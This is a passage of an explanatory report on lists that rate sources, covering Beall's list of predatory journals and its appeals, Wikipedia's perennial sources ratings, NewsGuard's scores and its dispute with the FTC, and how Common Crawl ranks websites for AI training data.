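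Beall divided his criteria into predatory practices and merely poor ones, which he said "do not equal predatory criteria". He put evidence that a publisher doesn't conduct genuine peer review in the second group. Taken literally, his criteria didn't count sham peer review as predatory, although Yeates considers it the one criterion that really matters.

Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, divided Beall's document into 57 criteria and classified them by how easily an outsider could check them. Only 18 could be checked from a single source without judgement, compared with 31 of DOAJ's 40. Another 14 required a subjective judgement, and only six of the 57 dealt with peer review. Olivarez, Bales and colleagues, in *Format Aside*, also found the criteria subjective when a panel of three applied them to library science journals.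 The panel found the same practices in many subscription journals, which Beall seldom listed.

Many respectable journals would fail some of Beall's criteria. Yeates cites the student-run *Harvard Educational Review* and the in-house *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. Neither was on the list, so Beall must have been using his own judgement about when a failure mattered. He also relied on what he called "back-channel" feedback from authors, which listed publishers couldn't see. Teixeira da Silva and Tsigaris regard the lack of specific reasons for each entry as the list's biggest fault. When Beall did comment on a publisher, he was often brief. Once he listed a publisher, all its journals counted as predatory.

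Some of Beall's comments had nothing to do with the criteria. Yeates quotes him calling Hyderabad, India, "one of the most corrupt cities on earth, I think", and warning readers about any business there. Beall made similarly broad remarks about Turkish higher education but not, Yeates observes, about Russia's, despite serious plagiarism problems there. He also listed services whose websites were in Arabic or mostly in Polish, with no sign that he could read them or had asked anyone who could. These quotations are good evidence of how Beall thought about certain places, but not of how many sound publishers he listed as a result, because Yeates didn't compare publishers of similar quality from different countries.

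Beall was also hostile to the business model of the publishers he assessed. When Esposito asked what one change he would make to scholarly communication, he said he would end payments from authors. He thought this was consistent with his view that some journals used the model well.

### The appeals board

In February 2013, the Canadian Center of Science and Education threatened to sue Beall, demanding $10,000 and its removal from his list. Two weeks later, he announced an appeals process. Barnaby Hughes, who served on the appeals board for almost its whole existence, believes the threat prompted the process. His memoir, *Peer-reviewing the Publishers*, is an unusually detailed record of appeals against a source list.

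Beall planned a three-member appeals committee but accepted all four people who applied. A publisher could appeal by email once every 60 days. Beall forwarded the appeal to the volunteers, who examined the publisher's website and conduct. Each recommended keeping or removing the entry, and Beall made the final decision. He asked the volunteers to act like peer reviewers, and publishers never learned who the volunteers were. The retired professor Marc Couture complained in University Affairs' *Steering clear of predatory open access journals* that outsiders knew nothing about the committee's membership or methods.

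The board received nineteen appeals between March 2013 and July 2016. Publishers may well have sent more, since the board saw only what Beall passed on. At one point he forwarded nothing for almost a year, and in June 2015 he told Hughes that he was having trouble "keeping up with everything". That autumn, a publisher threatened legal action, saying he had waited four months for an answer. A lawyer for another journal wrote that its manager had twice tried and failed to reach Beall.

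Many of the appeals were easy to reject. One publisher advertised a bogus impact factor, used the same ISSN for two journals and let escort services advertise on its website. A supposedly American journal had no connection to the United States except its registration in Delaware, and listed the editor of its Arabic section as Tony Montana, the name of the gangster in *Scarface*.

But in three of the first four appeals, the members whose opinions Hughes records thought the publisher was not predatory or should come off the list. Hughes doesn't report what Beall did in those cases, and no publisher in his account wins removal. Several academics told Yeates, however, that Beall had been open to arguments for removing journals, so he may have corrected some entries without involving the board.

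The volunteers could be harsh too. In May 2014 they considered an African publisher of more than 100 journals. The publisher had replied at length to every criterion, and none of the volunteers could find a major problem, but they decided its scholarship was poor and recommended keeping it on the list.

Only one publisher appealed twice. Hughes doesn't name it, but describes it as a "Chinese" publisher registered in Switzerland. In its first appeal, in April 2014, it answered Beall's criteria one by one over eight pages. The Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association, a trade body, had recently investigated the publisher and found that it met the membership requirements. Hughes was unsatisfied because the association hadn't explained its conclusion and the publisher hadn't answered the specific complaints in a blog post by Beall. He recommended leaving the publisher on the list "pending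 further information".

Eighteen months later, the publisher replied with thirteen pages on the criteria and three on the board's comments. Hughes found its rebuttal of the blog post detailed and mostly convincing. He also learned from the reply that Beall had received relevant documents and not shared them with the board. The publisher objected that Hughes's first recommendation had presumed its guilt, and he agreed. This time he and one other member voted to remove the publisher from the list. A third proposed removing the publisher but keeping the journal with the most retractions, and the fourth voted to reject the appeal. Hughes doesn't say what Beall decided.

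The publisher had thus spent a year and a half on a public list of suspected predatory publishers while a reviewer waited for it to dispel his doubts. NLM and Clarivate also put the burden of proof on a publisher that appeals, but they tell it what they found wrong. A rejection from MEDLINE means only that a journal has not earned an endorsement, whereas Beall was accusing publishers of misconduct, which ordinarily calls for stronger evidence from the accuser.

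### Threats and closure

In May 2013 the publisher OMICS threatened to sue Beall for $1 billion. It never used the appeals process. Three years later the US Federal Trade Commission charged OMICS with deceiving authors about peer review, editorial boards and fees, the kinds of practice Beall had warned about.

Other publishers pressured his employer instead. According to Beall, they found senior officials on the university's website and repeatedly emailed them complaints about him, hoping the officials would silence him to stop the emails. In WNYC Studios' *Beall's List*, he said that most of the pressure on him was indirect, and that the closer people were to his university, the less they respected the list. Retraction Watch reported that criticism from Frontiers, a large open-access publisher on the list, led the university to investigate him.

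On January 15, 2017, Beall took down the blog and everything on it without explanation. That June he wrote that he had faced "intense pressure" from the university and feared for his job. In C&RL News' *Open access, power, and privilege*, his supervisor denied having pressured him and quoted a university statement that his tenured post was never at risk and that the university knew of nobody there who had asked him to close the site. Both accounts could be honest, because an investigation and years of forwarded complaints might have felt like pressure to Beall even if no one gave him an order.

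Whatever the cause, institutions whose rules relied on the list suddenly lost it. Beall had no successor, and no organisation had agreed to maintain the list or handle unfinished appeals.

### How accurate was the list?

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted fake research papers with major flaws to 304 open-access publishers. He took 167 from DOAJ, 121 from Beall's list and 16 that were on both, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 seemed to be abandoned. Among the publishers on Beall's list that handled the paper, 82% accepted it.

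In 2015 psychologists and other researchers in Poland and Britain invented an academic called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud") and applied on her behalf to join editorial boards. *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues, 2017) describes her as hopelessly unqualified, with no journal articles, no citations and a list of books that didn't exist. Two postgraduates who didn't know the study's purpose chose 120 journals each from Beall's list, DOAJ and Journal Citation Reports (Clarivate's directory of journals with an impact factor). The researchers emailed each journal once and waited six months.

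| | Beall's list | DOAJ | Journal Citation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Bohannon's fake paper | 82% | 45% | Not tested |
| Appointed Szust | 40 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Replied without appointing her | 15 | 45 | 48 |
| Did not reply | 65 | 67 | 72 |

Four journals immediately made her editor-in-chief. At least a dozen journals, across both groups that accepted her, asked for or strongly encouraged some kind of payment or profit. One publisher proposed splitting the income from a conference 60 to 40. When the researchers revealed the hoax, several journals denied having appointed her.

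The results support Beall up to a point. Journals on his list did much worse than those in DOAJ both times, so being on the list was a real warning sign. Among journals that replied to Szust, nearly three quarters of those on Beall's list appointed her, compared with 15% of those in DOAJ. But only a third of the 120 journals from his list appointed her, and more than half never replied, which could reflect either good judgment or neglect.

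The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open access sting reveals deception, missed opportunities* (2013) argues from the 82% that Beall was falsely accusing nearly one publisher in five. That infers too much from how each publisher handled a single paper. A publisher that rejected it could still lie about its editors, and an honest but careless one could accept it. Bohannon's test also had no comparison group of subscription journals, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better. The experiments do establish a difference between groups, but a university that refuses credit for every paper from a listed publisher needs evidence about individual publishers.

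Strinzel and colleagues compared two blocklists and two allowlists as they stood in December 2018. One blocklist was a copy of Beall's that an anonymous academic was updating, and the other came from Cabells, a Texas company that sells information on journals. The allowlists were DOAJ and a second Cabells product. Only 234 journals were on both blocklists, out of 1,404 on Beall's and 10,671 on Cabells'. This exaggerates the disagreement, because Beall listed only standalone journals by name and covered the rest by listing their publishers. The publisher lists overlapped more, with 296 of Cabells' 473 publishers also on Beall's. But the researchers suspect that Cabells may have used Beall's list as a source, so this overlap may not be independent confirmation.

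Strinzel, Severin and colleagues also found 72 journals that seemed to be on both a blocklist and an allowlist. Cabells then told them that its blocklist had contained errors, and their 2022 correction reduced the total to 61. Of the 37 journals that had appeared on both Cabells' blocklist and DOAJ, 11 had been counted because of Cabells' errors. The amended blocklist had 347 fewer journals. Comparing a blocklist with an allowlist is therefore an easy way to find entries that need rechecking, though it doesn't show which list is wrong.

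### Neylon against blocklists, Anderson for a better one

When the list vanished, many librarians asked who would replace it. Cameron Neylon, a professor of research communications at Curtin University in Australia, answered that nobody should. His objections would apply even to a blocklist run by someone much more careful than Beall. A blocklist is always out of date, because a publisher has to misbehave before anyone can list it. It also implies guilt by association for everyone it names, and is likely to include newcomers who are experimenting or inexperienced.

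Neylon argued that a publisher suing over a blocklist wants to destroy it, while one suing over an allowlist wants to be added to it and so has an interest in preserving it. He therefore thought it foolish to build an evaluation system on a blocklist, and recommended existing allowlists such as DOAJ and Web of Science, with some way for authors to argue for exceptions.

He also claimed that an allowlist is complete by definition, because it contains everyone who has been certified. A reader replied that an empty list would be complete in that sense too. An allowlist meant to identify legitimate publishers will always miss some of them. For example, Frantsvåg found about 18,000 potential candidates for DOAJ that were not in it.

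The librarian Rick Anderson had made the opposite case in The Scholarly Kitchen in August 2015, while Beall's list was still running. He argued that absence from an allowlist isn't enough reason for an author to avoid a publisher, which may be new, waiting for a decision or just below the standard. A blocklist can also expose mistakes in an allowlist. The researcher Walt Crawford had used Beall's list as a starting point to identify just over 900 questionable journals in DOAJ, before it tightened its criteria and removed many journals.

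Anderson wanted to replace "predatory" with "deceptive", so that a list-maker would have to show that a publisher had misled someone, and not merely that it was bad at its job. He proposed seven rules:

- publish clear criteria;
- apply them to every publisher, whatever its business model;
- give specific reasons with each entry;
- publish the steps for appealing and for getting off the list;
- decide appeals promptly and publish the reasons for refusals;
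- announce removals and explain them;
- admit mistakes publicly.

Beall partly met the first of Anderson's rules and had an appeals procedure, but he fell short on most of the others. Anderson expected that following all of them would be expensive and would still attract lawsuits, so he was not sure any organisation would pay for it. His rules address much of Neylon's criticism about unfairness, but they do less about delay and nothing about the incentive to destroy the list. Someone choosing a single journal can sensibly consult both kinds of list and then look at the journal itself. An institution that needs an automatic rule has to decide whether it would rather accept some bad journals or reject some good ones.

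### Copies, a paid successor and a retraction

Vence reported in *On Blacklists and Whitelists* that Cabells announced its own blocklist a few months after Beall's disappeared. The Cabells list covers subscription journals as well as open-access ones and gives the violations Cabells has found at each journal, which satisfies two of Anderson's rules. It listed more than 6,800 journals in late 2017. But only subscribers can see it, so an author whose university hasn't paid may not be able to check an entry. Strinzel and colleagues couldn't update their comparison in 2022 because the price of the data had risen tenfold.

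Changing lists can also change who gets credit for their work. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes a funding system that screened researchers' publications against Beall's list until it closed, then against Cabells. At the next screening, the number of questionable journals fell by 120. Some of those journals may have improved or dropped out for other reasons, but the screeners saw the decrease as a reason to use either kind of list with great care.

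Meanwhile, the free list stayed in circulation. Its anonymous keeper has added entries, and Lafayette College Library in the United States links to a copy that contains the original list and some additions. Czech Technical University's *Beall's list of predatory journals* (2022) recommended a version nearly six years after the closure. The Indonesian university posted its copy in March 2022, but the text dates from about the end of 2012, when Beall had listed fewer than a quarter of the publishers he eventually named. That page would still include any publisher that later persuaded Beall to remove it.

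Researchers kept using Beall's list as data after he took it down, which led to a bitter dispute in 2021. That February, the Czech economists Vít Macháček and Martin Srholec published a paper in *Scientometrics* that used the list to find suspect journals in Scopus, Elsevier's large citation database, and compared how much researchers in different countries published in them. The analysis included journals from the publisher Frontiers. In May its chief executive editor, Fred Fenter, demanded that *Scientometrics* retract the paper at once, calling the list "biased, unreliable, unvalidated, and unavailable", as Retraction Watch reported.

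The authors replied that they had acknowledged the list's limitations, and that it had become the main source of data in this field, including for papers in *Science* and three earlier ones in *Scientometrics*. The editor commissioned new reviews and retracted the paper in September. In his notice, he objected to the use of a blocklist without a control group and to general conclusions about authors from certain regions. Srholec called the decision political. Ismael Rafols, an editorial board member, considered resigning and thought a correction would have been the right remedy for any flaws. Another board member, Cassidy Sugimoto, accused the journal of putting private interests ahead of scientific standards. The authors later published the paper in a different journal and, in an acknowledgement, blamed pressure from Frontiers for the retraction.

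A publisher with money at stake shouldn't be able to get a paper retracted by demanding it, and the sequence of events looks bad for *Scientometrics*. But Fenter's complaint about the data had some merit. The two stings suggest that Beall's list is accurate enough to show that one large group of journals is worse, on average, than another. Comparing countries also requires that Beall judged publishers from each country by the same standard. If he was quicker to suspect publishers from India or Turkey, and researchers there often publish with local firms, those countries will look worse even if their journals are no worse than others. Adding more papers to the analysis wouldn't remove that error, because they would be classified using the same list.

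## Lists that rate news sources: Wikipedia and NewsGuard

Wikipedia's editors and the company NewsGuard rate news outlets that didn't ask to be rated, as Beall did with journals. Wikipedia's ratings influence which sources its articles cite, and developers such as the *Olmo 3* team train models on those articles. NewsGuard sells its ratings directly to AI companies.

### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

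Since 2018, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia have kept what they call the perennial sources list, a table of sources whose reliability they have had to discuss again and again. Wikipedia's own article on the subject, *Perennial sources list*, describes five categories:

| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
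| Marginally reliable | They have no consensus, or it depends on the case | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about living people | *The Federalist*, *Daily Kos* |
| Deprecated | They should cite it only in rare cases, such as uncontroversial facts about itself | *The Sun*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | They can't add a link to it without special permission | OpIndia, Natural News |

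Some ratings cover only one topic or period. The *New York Post* is rated marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. CNET, a technology site, has three ratings: reliable before its sale in October 2020, uncertain for the next two years, and unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

Wikipedia editors argue about sources on a public noticeboard, where they compare an outlet's record with the site's guideline on reliable sources. To deprecate a source, an editor must open a request for comment, a more formal discussion. The arguments stay in a public archive, so an outlet can read what people said against it. Wikipedia's list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* includes only outlets that editors have argued about repeatedly. That would leave out most regional news sites, which editors have to judge case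 by case.

Wikipedia's two lowest categories, deprecated and blacklisted, are easily confused. Editors have agreed that a deprecated source is nearly always unfit to cite, but the software still lets them cite it. According to a 2021 copy of Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, registered users may see a warning, and the software may undo the edit if the person isn't logged in. An edit that adds a blacklisted link fails with an error message. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes the blacklist as a separate mechanism used mainly against spam, but the health site Healthline is on it for publishing misinformation. Editors put Breitbart News in both categories in 2018, after separate requests.

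Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a Wikipedia citation fell by more than two thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. The figure combines deprecated and blacklisted sources, so it doesn't show how much deprecation achieves without the technical block.

Anyone who wants to change a rating has to start another discussion. Editors agreed in 2010 that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. They advised caution about its science and politics coverage in 2020, called that coverage marginally reliable in 2022, and had downgraded it to generally unreliable by June 2024. Ratings can also improve. In 2019 editors deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine along with a batch of outlets linked to Russian disinformation. The next year, according to the channel's entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial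 sources/1*), someone pointed out that the discussion had never specifically considered it. Editors then discussed the channel itself and gave it the slightly better rating of "generally unreliable". The published rules of MEDLINE, Web of Science and DOAJ don't offer this kind of documented correction.

All this applies only to English. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union unit that tracks Russian disinformation, found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. A developer who trains a model on many language editions therefore trains it on articles based on sources that editors of the English edition had blocked.

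### The Anti-Defamation League decision

One of the most disputed ratings is that of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism. In April 2024 Wikipedia editors began discussing separately whether the ADL was reliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its database of hate symbols.

About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL in every context, and others thought it categorically unreliable. Its critics pointed out that it had started counting pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents, that its own staff had criticised statements by its chief executive, and that it used a definition of antisemitism that many consider too broad.

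A Wikipedia administrator then assessed the consensus, and reached a different answer to each of the three questions in June. The ADL was now considered generally unreliable on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. It remained roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism weren't involved. Editors could cite the database for a symbol's existence and simple facts about it, but not for its history. Editors then rewrote the list entry to match.

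The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation. More than 40 other organisations, including the Jewish Federations of North America, also objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in the community's ratings. The ADL could therefore only try to persuade editors to reopen the question.

This procedure was much more careful than Beall's. Anyone can check the arguments in the archive, and editors limited the downgrade to the subject on which they found fault, although the journalist Stephen Harrison noted that headlines had suggested a total ban. The main weakness is that the 120 participants chose themselves, and a subject like this one attracts people who already have strong views. Readers can't check whether a different 120 people would have reached the same result. Critics of the list also complain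 that nobody knows who the editors are or how Wikipedia vets them.

### Does the list lean left?

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year, wants to abolish its list of source ratings. In *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* (2025), he calls the list ideologically one-sided and says it effectively blacklists outlets that editors dislike. He thinks Wikipedia now represents a single worldview, which he calls "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive). Sanger would let editors cite any outlet where it is relevant and tell readers how different groups regard it. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, also called the list biased in 2025.

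Editors usually answer such charges by distinguishing bias from unreliability, as they did in 2010 when they called Fox News biased but reliable. They have also deprecated left-wing outlets, including Occupy Democrats, the Grayzone and MintPress News. They say the list doesn't ban anything, but this is less reassuring when citations to deprecated and blacklisted sources disappear so quickly. Abolishing the list would have a drawback too, because editors introduced deprecation mainly to avoid repeating the same arguments. Wikipedia later banned Sanger, but that doesn't affect whether he was right.

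In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2024) analysed nearly 30 million citations in the English edition and found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news outlets. The preference remained after they accounted for factual reliability, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. This counts against the simplest defence, that editors pick the most accurate outlets and these happen to be liberal, although that defence could still hold if the reliability ratings are skewed or too coarse.

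The study doesn't show that the list caused the lean, since editors may have preferred the same outlets before 2018. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson has described how the list and the lean could reinforce each other. When editors began to classify news sources by reliability, they took sides on contested subjects, and the articles became firmly critical of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some editors, including many of the more conservative ones, disliked the change. Some of them left, and so were not there to vote on later ratings.

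Grokipedia gives some idea of what happens without the list. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this encyclopedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, and xAI's model, Grok, writes its articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the two sites in *What did Elon change?* and found that much of Grokipedia closely follows Wikipedia's text, but that its citations are very different. It cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars, which it links to dozens of times.

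The researchers got a similar result using outside scholars' ratings of source quality, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on Wikipedia's ratings, which Sanger could dispute. Whatever its bias, Wikipedia's list evidently keeps out some very bad sources, such as Stormfront, which few people would defend as a reference. The comparison can't show whether Sanger's alternative would do so too, because he proposed that human editors use their judgment, not that a model choose the citations.

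### NewsGuard's scores

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its staff have rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They score each website from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
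| Doesn't publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, with any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

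Each criterion is pass or fail. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't practical when people have to rate thousands of sites. The effect on a small publisher can be large. To pass the corrections criterion, a site more than a year old must have published at least one correction a year. A careful local paper that has printed none lately, doesn't name its owner or editor, and gives no details about its reporters would score 70, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions".

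A site that failed the two most important criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passed the other seven would score 60 and get the same label. In practice, such a site would probably also fail the corrections criterion, because leaving serious falsehoods uncorrected is a reason to fail it. That would lower its score to 47.5 and its label to "Proceed with Caution". So the two sites can usually be told apart by their scores, but a developer who sees only the label could miss the difference between missing paperwork and false stories.

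The last four criteria, worth 25 points, mostly concern what a site discloses, and a dishonest publisher can meet several of them by adding a few pages. The corrections criterion is harder to fake, because a written policy isn't enough and a site fails if it corrects errors only when NewsGuard asks about them.

NewsGuard gives outlets more opportunity to respond than Beall did. Its analysts ask a publisher for comment before publishing a failing mark on any criterion, and they include relevant replies in a "Nutrition Label", a written explanation with evidence for each mark. Under NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, a publisher can report a factual error at any time, or change its practices and ask for a new review without a waiting period. NewsGuard's own staff handle the complaints. The company says nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a higher score. Those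 changes may have improved the journalism or only added something like an "About us" page, and the figure doesn't measure how often NewsGuard found that its own rating had been wrong.

Wikipedia's editors and NewsGuard can rank the same outlets in opposite orders. NewsGuard says it scores Fox News above MSNBC (now MS NOW) and the right-wing *Daily Caller* above the left-wing *Daily Kos*. Wikipedia's editors rate MSNBC as generally reliable and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. They have deprecated the *Daily Caller* and rate the *Daily Kos* "generally unreliable", which is a milder category. The lists measure somewhat different things, because NewsGuard gives points for disclosure and scores a website as a whole, but an AI developer favouring reliable news would still rank these outlets differently depending on which list it used.

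### Selling ratings to AI companies

NewsGuard offers its ratings to AI developers as training data, so that a model learns to draw on high-scoring sites. NewsGuard says Microsoft's Copilot was the first AI system to get access. Developers can also license the scores to display beside the sources a chatbot cites, with a link to the full explanation.

The company also sells a test of how readily an AI system repeats false stories, for a small fee that it credits towards a licence if the developer later buys its data. Because NewsGuard sells both the test and the remedy, it has a commercial reason to find that models without its data do badly. Its findings may still be right, but a developer would be wise to have someone else test whether the ratings improve its system's answers.

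Advertising agencies also buy NewsGuard's ratings. Software places online advertisements on tens of thousands of sites, so brands can end up paying for propaganda by accident. NewsGuard reported, for example, that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unknowingly the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site the Russian government controls. Agencies can use the ratings to avoid such sites, so a low score can reduce an outlet's advertising revenue.

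### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. On May 20 the agency sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes 31 requests, which cover the period since January 2018 and subjects including the company's ratings, methods, customers and finances.

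Any advertiser is free to avoid a news site, but the FTC's theory was that advertising agencies, which are supposed to compete, had agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers, so that a listed outlet would lose business from all of them. The FTC also sent demands to sixteen other organisations.

In June 2025, the FTC approved the advertising group Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic on condition that the combined company make no agreements to steer advertising by publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, and other conservative commenters told the agency that this might not be enough. In September, the FTC widened its definition of such viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards, which are almost exactly what NewsGuard assesses in the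 ratings it sells.

NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages, and in January 2026 FTC staff dropped or narrowed most of the remaining requests. The next day the company asked the FTC to cancel the demand. On February 6 it sued the agency and Ferguson in federal court in Washington.

NewsGuard mainly argues that its ratings are journalism, which the First Amendment protects from government punishment even if the ratings are biased. It denies any bias and notes that Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low scores, had also sued it and lost. It presented evidence that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, which makes it an odd target for a competition inquiry. As evidence of motive, it quoted Ferguson's public remarks, including one about using the FTC's "coercive power" to make online publishers do what the agency says.

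In March, the FTC refused to cancel the demand, in an order Ferguson wrote himself. He answered that his remarks described enforcement priorities, that organisations with quite different activities had received similar demands, and that NewsGuard couldn't name a specific publication for which the agency had retaliated. The demand carried no penalty unless a court enforced it. Ferguson also saw no sign that NewsGuard had changed what it published. However, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*, NewsGuard's lawyer told Judge Dabney Friedrich that the company had stopped issuing reports on misinformation in domestic advertising.

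The two sides also disagreed about harm. In its petition to the FTC, NewsGuard put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from services to advertisers. In court, its lawyer cited a much larger amount, over 30% of *total* revenue, and said that several advertising companies had backed out of contracts.

On April 15, 2026, three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled with the FTC and eight states. UPI reported that they admitted no wrongdoing. Under the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), Dentsu may not rely on lists that sort publishers by the truth of their reporting or by someone else's journalistic standards, unless an advertiser expressly asks it to. It also may not offer one client's list to another. The order lasts ten years.

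An advertiser can therefore still choose NewsGuard, but its agency can't choose it on the advertiser's behalf. The order covers more than the alleged collusion, which takes at least two competitors, because it also binds Dentsu when it acts alone. Competition settlements sometimes restrict more than the original conduct to prevent a repeat, but a rule aimed only at collusion wouldn't need to mention truth or journalistic standards.

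The day after the settlement, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse by extending the Omnicom conditions to more of its potential customers. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Friedrich then declined to issue a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC broke the law. In a parallel case, the media watchdog Media Matters had won an injunction against a similar demand, which the FTC withdrew on the same day as its demand to NewsGuard.

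NewsGuard appealed. Havas later accepted a similar order, so the six largest agencies are now all under such orders, according to the FTC. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that in early October a panel of appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused. The appeal appears to be undecided.

### Open procedure and political pressure

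NewsGuard had published its criteria, explained its scores and invited replies, but this did not protect it. It mattered more that the government could reach its customers. Beall's critics had similarly gone to his employer. Wikipedia has no advertising agencies as customers, and its host refuses to overrule its editors, but the editors are vulnerable. Harrison reported in *Slate* in 2025 that the creators of Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, wanted to reveal editors' identities. The Heritage Foundation, the organisation behind the plan, is now deprecated and blacklisted on Wikipedia.

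Openness makes it possible to test an accusation of bias, though nobody in the FTC dispute did so properly. NewsGuard picked its own examples of conservative outlets that scored higher than liberal ones, and the FTC's case didn't depend on whether the scores were accurate. A fair test would ask people to apply the nine criteria to articles from comparable left-wing and right-wing outlets without knowing which outlet published each one. Some criteria, such as disclosure of ownership, would have to be checked separately.

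Two American lists are also too few to show whether publishing a list attracts political attacks. Both were public enough for an outlet to find its rating and complain to a politician. An AI developer's unpublished list might avoid such attacks, since publishers wouldn't know they were on it. But an official might also get that list changed with a phone call, and nobody outside the company would find out.

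## What AI developers publish about choosing training sources

Wikipedia's editors publish their rating of *The Sun* and their reasons for it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish nothing comparable about the websites they train on. The three companies began publishing general descriptions of their training data in a standard form only when California and the European Union required it. The best-documented choices happen earlier, at Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive of web pages is the starting point for most open datasets.

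### How Common Crawl ranks websites

Gil Elbaz left Google in 2007, worried that its data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He founded Common Crawl so that small companies and researchers could have crawl data too. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), training language models was never Common Crawl's mission, but it became the main use of its data. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, which had one employee when GPT-3 appeared.

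Baack interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer in mid-2023. They explained that other companies used to donate lists of web addresses for the crawler to start from. The donations dwindled, and since 2017 Common Crawl has automated nearly all of its selection with harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a website from all the others. The usual formula for the score of a domain x is

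H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every domain y other than x, and d(y, x) is the fewest links needed to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose 40 domains link to the newspaper that reported on the swimming pool. They add 40 to its score. If a national broadcaster then links to the paper, and 50,000 domains link to the broadcaster, those domains are at most two links from the paper and together add at least 25,000. A spammer who owns 1,000 domains and links them all to one site adds only about 1,000 to its score. This may be why Common Crawl's engineer considers the measure better than the alternatives at avoiding spam. However, a careful local paper can also score badly because no well-connected site has ever linked to it.

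Common Crawl calculates one score per domain and applies it to all the domain's pages. A high score makes a domain more likely to be in a crawl and increases the number of pages the crawler takes from it. The software then raises the priority of pages that are new or that it hasn't fetched recently. A monthly quota limits the crawl, and there is no fixed minimum score. In August 2023 the database held 25 billion addresses and a crawl stopped at about three billion pages, roughly one for every eight addresses. Common Crawl still gives three billion pages as the size of a crawl. It says it uses harmonic centrality alongside PageRank, a Google measure that gives more weight to links from important sites.

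Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would be worse because it would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more "junk". The quota is therefore a judgement about quality, although nobody reads the pages. Common Crawl otherwise avoids curation. The director wants to keep even hate speech, since a researcher might need to measure it, and leaves filtering to the archive's users. Staff intervene mainly when the crawler risks getting stuck in a network of interlinked spam pages.

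### Why it isn't a copy of the web

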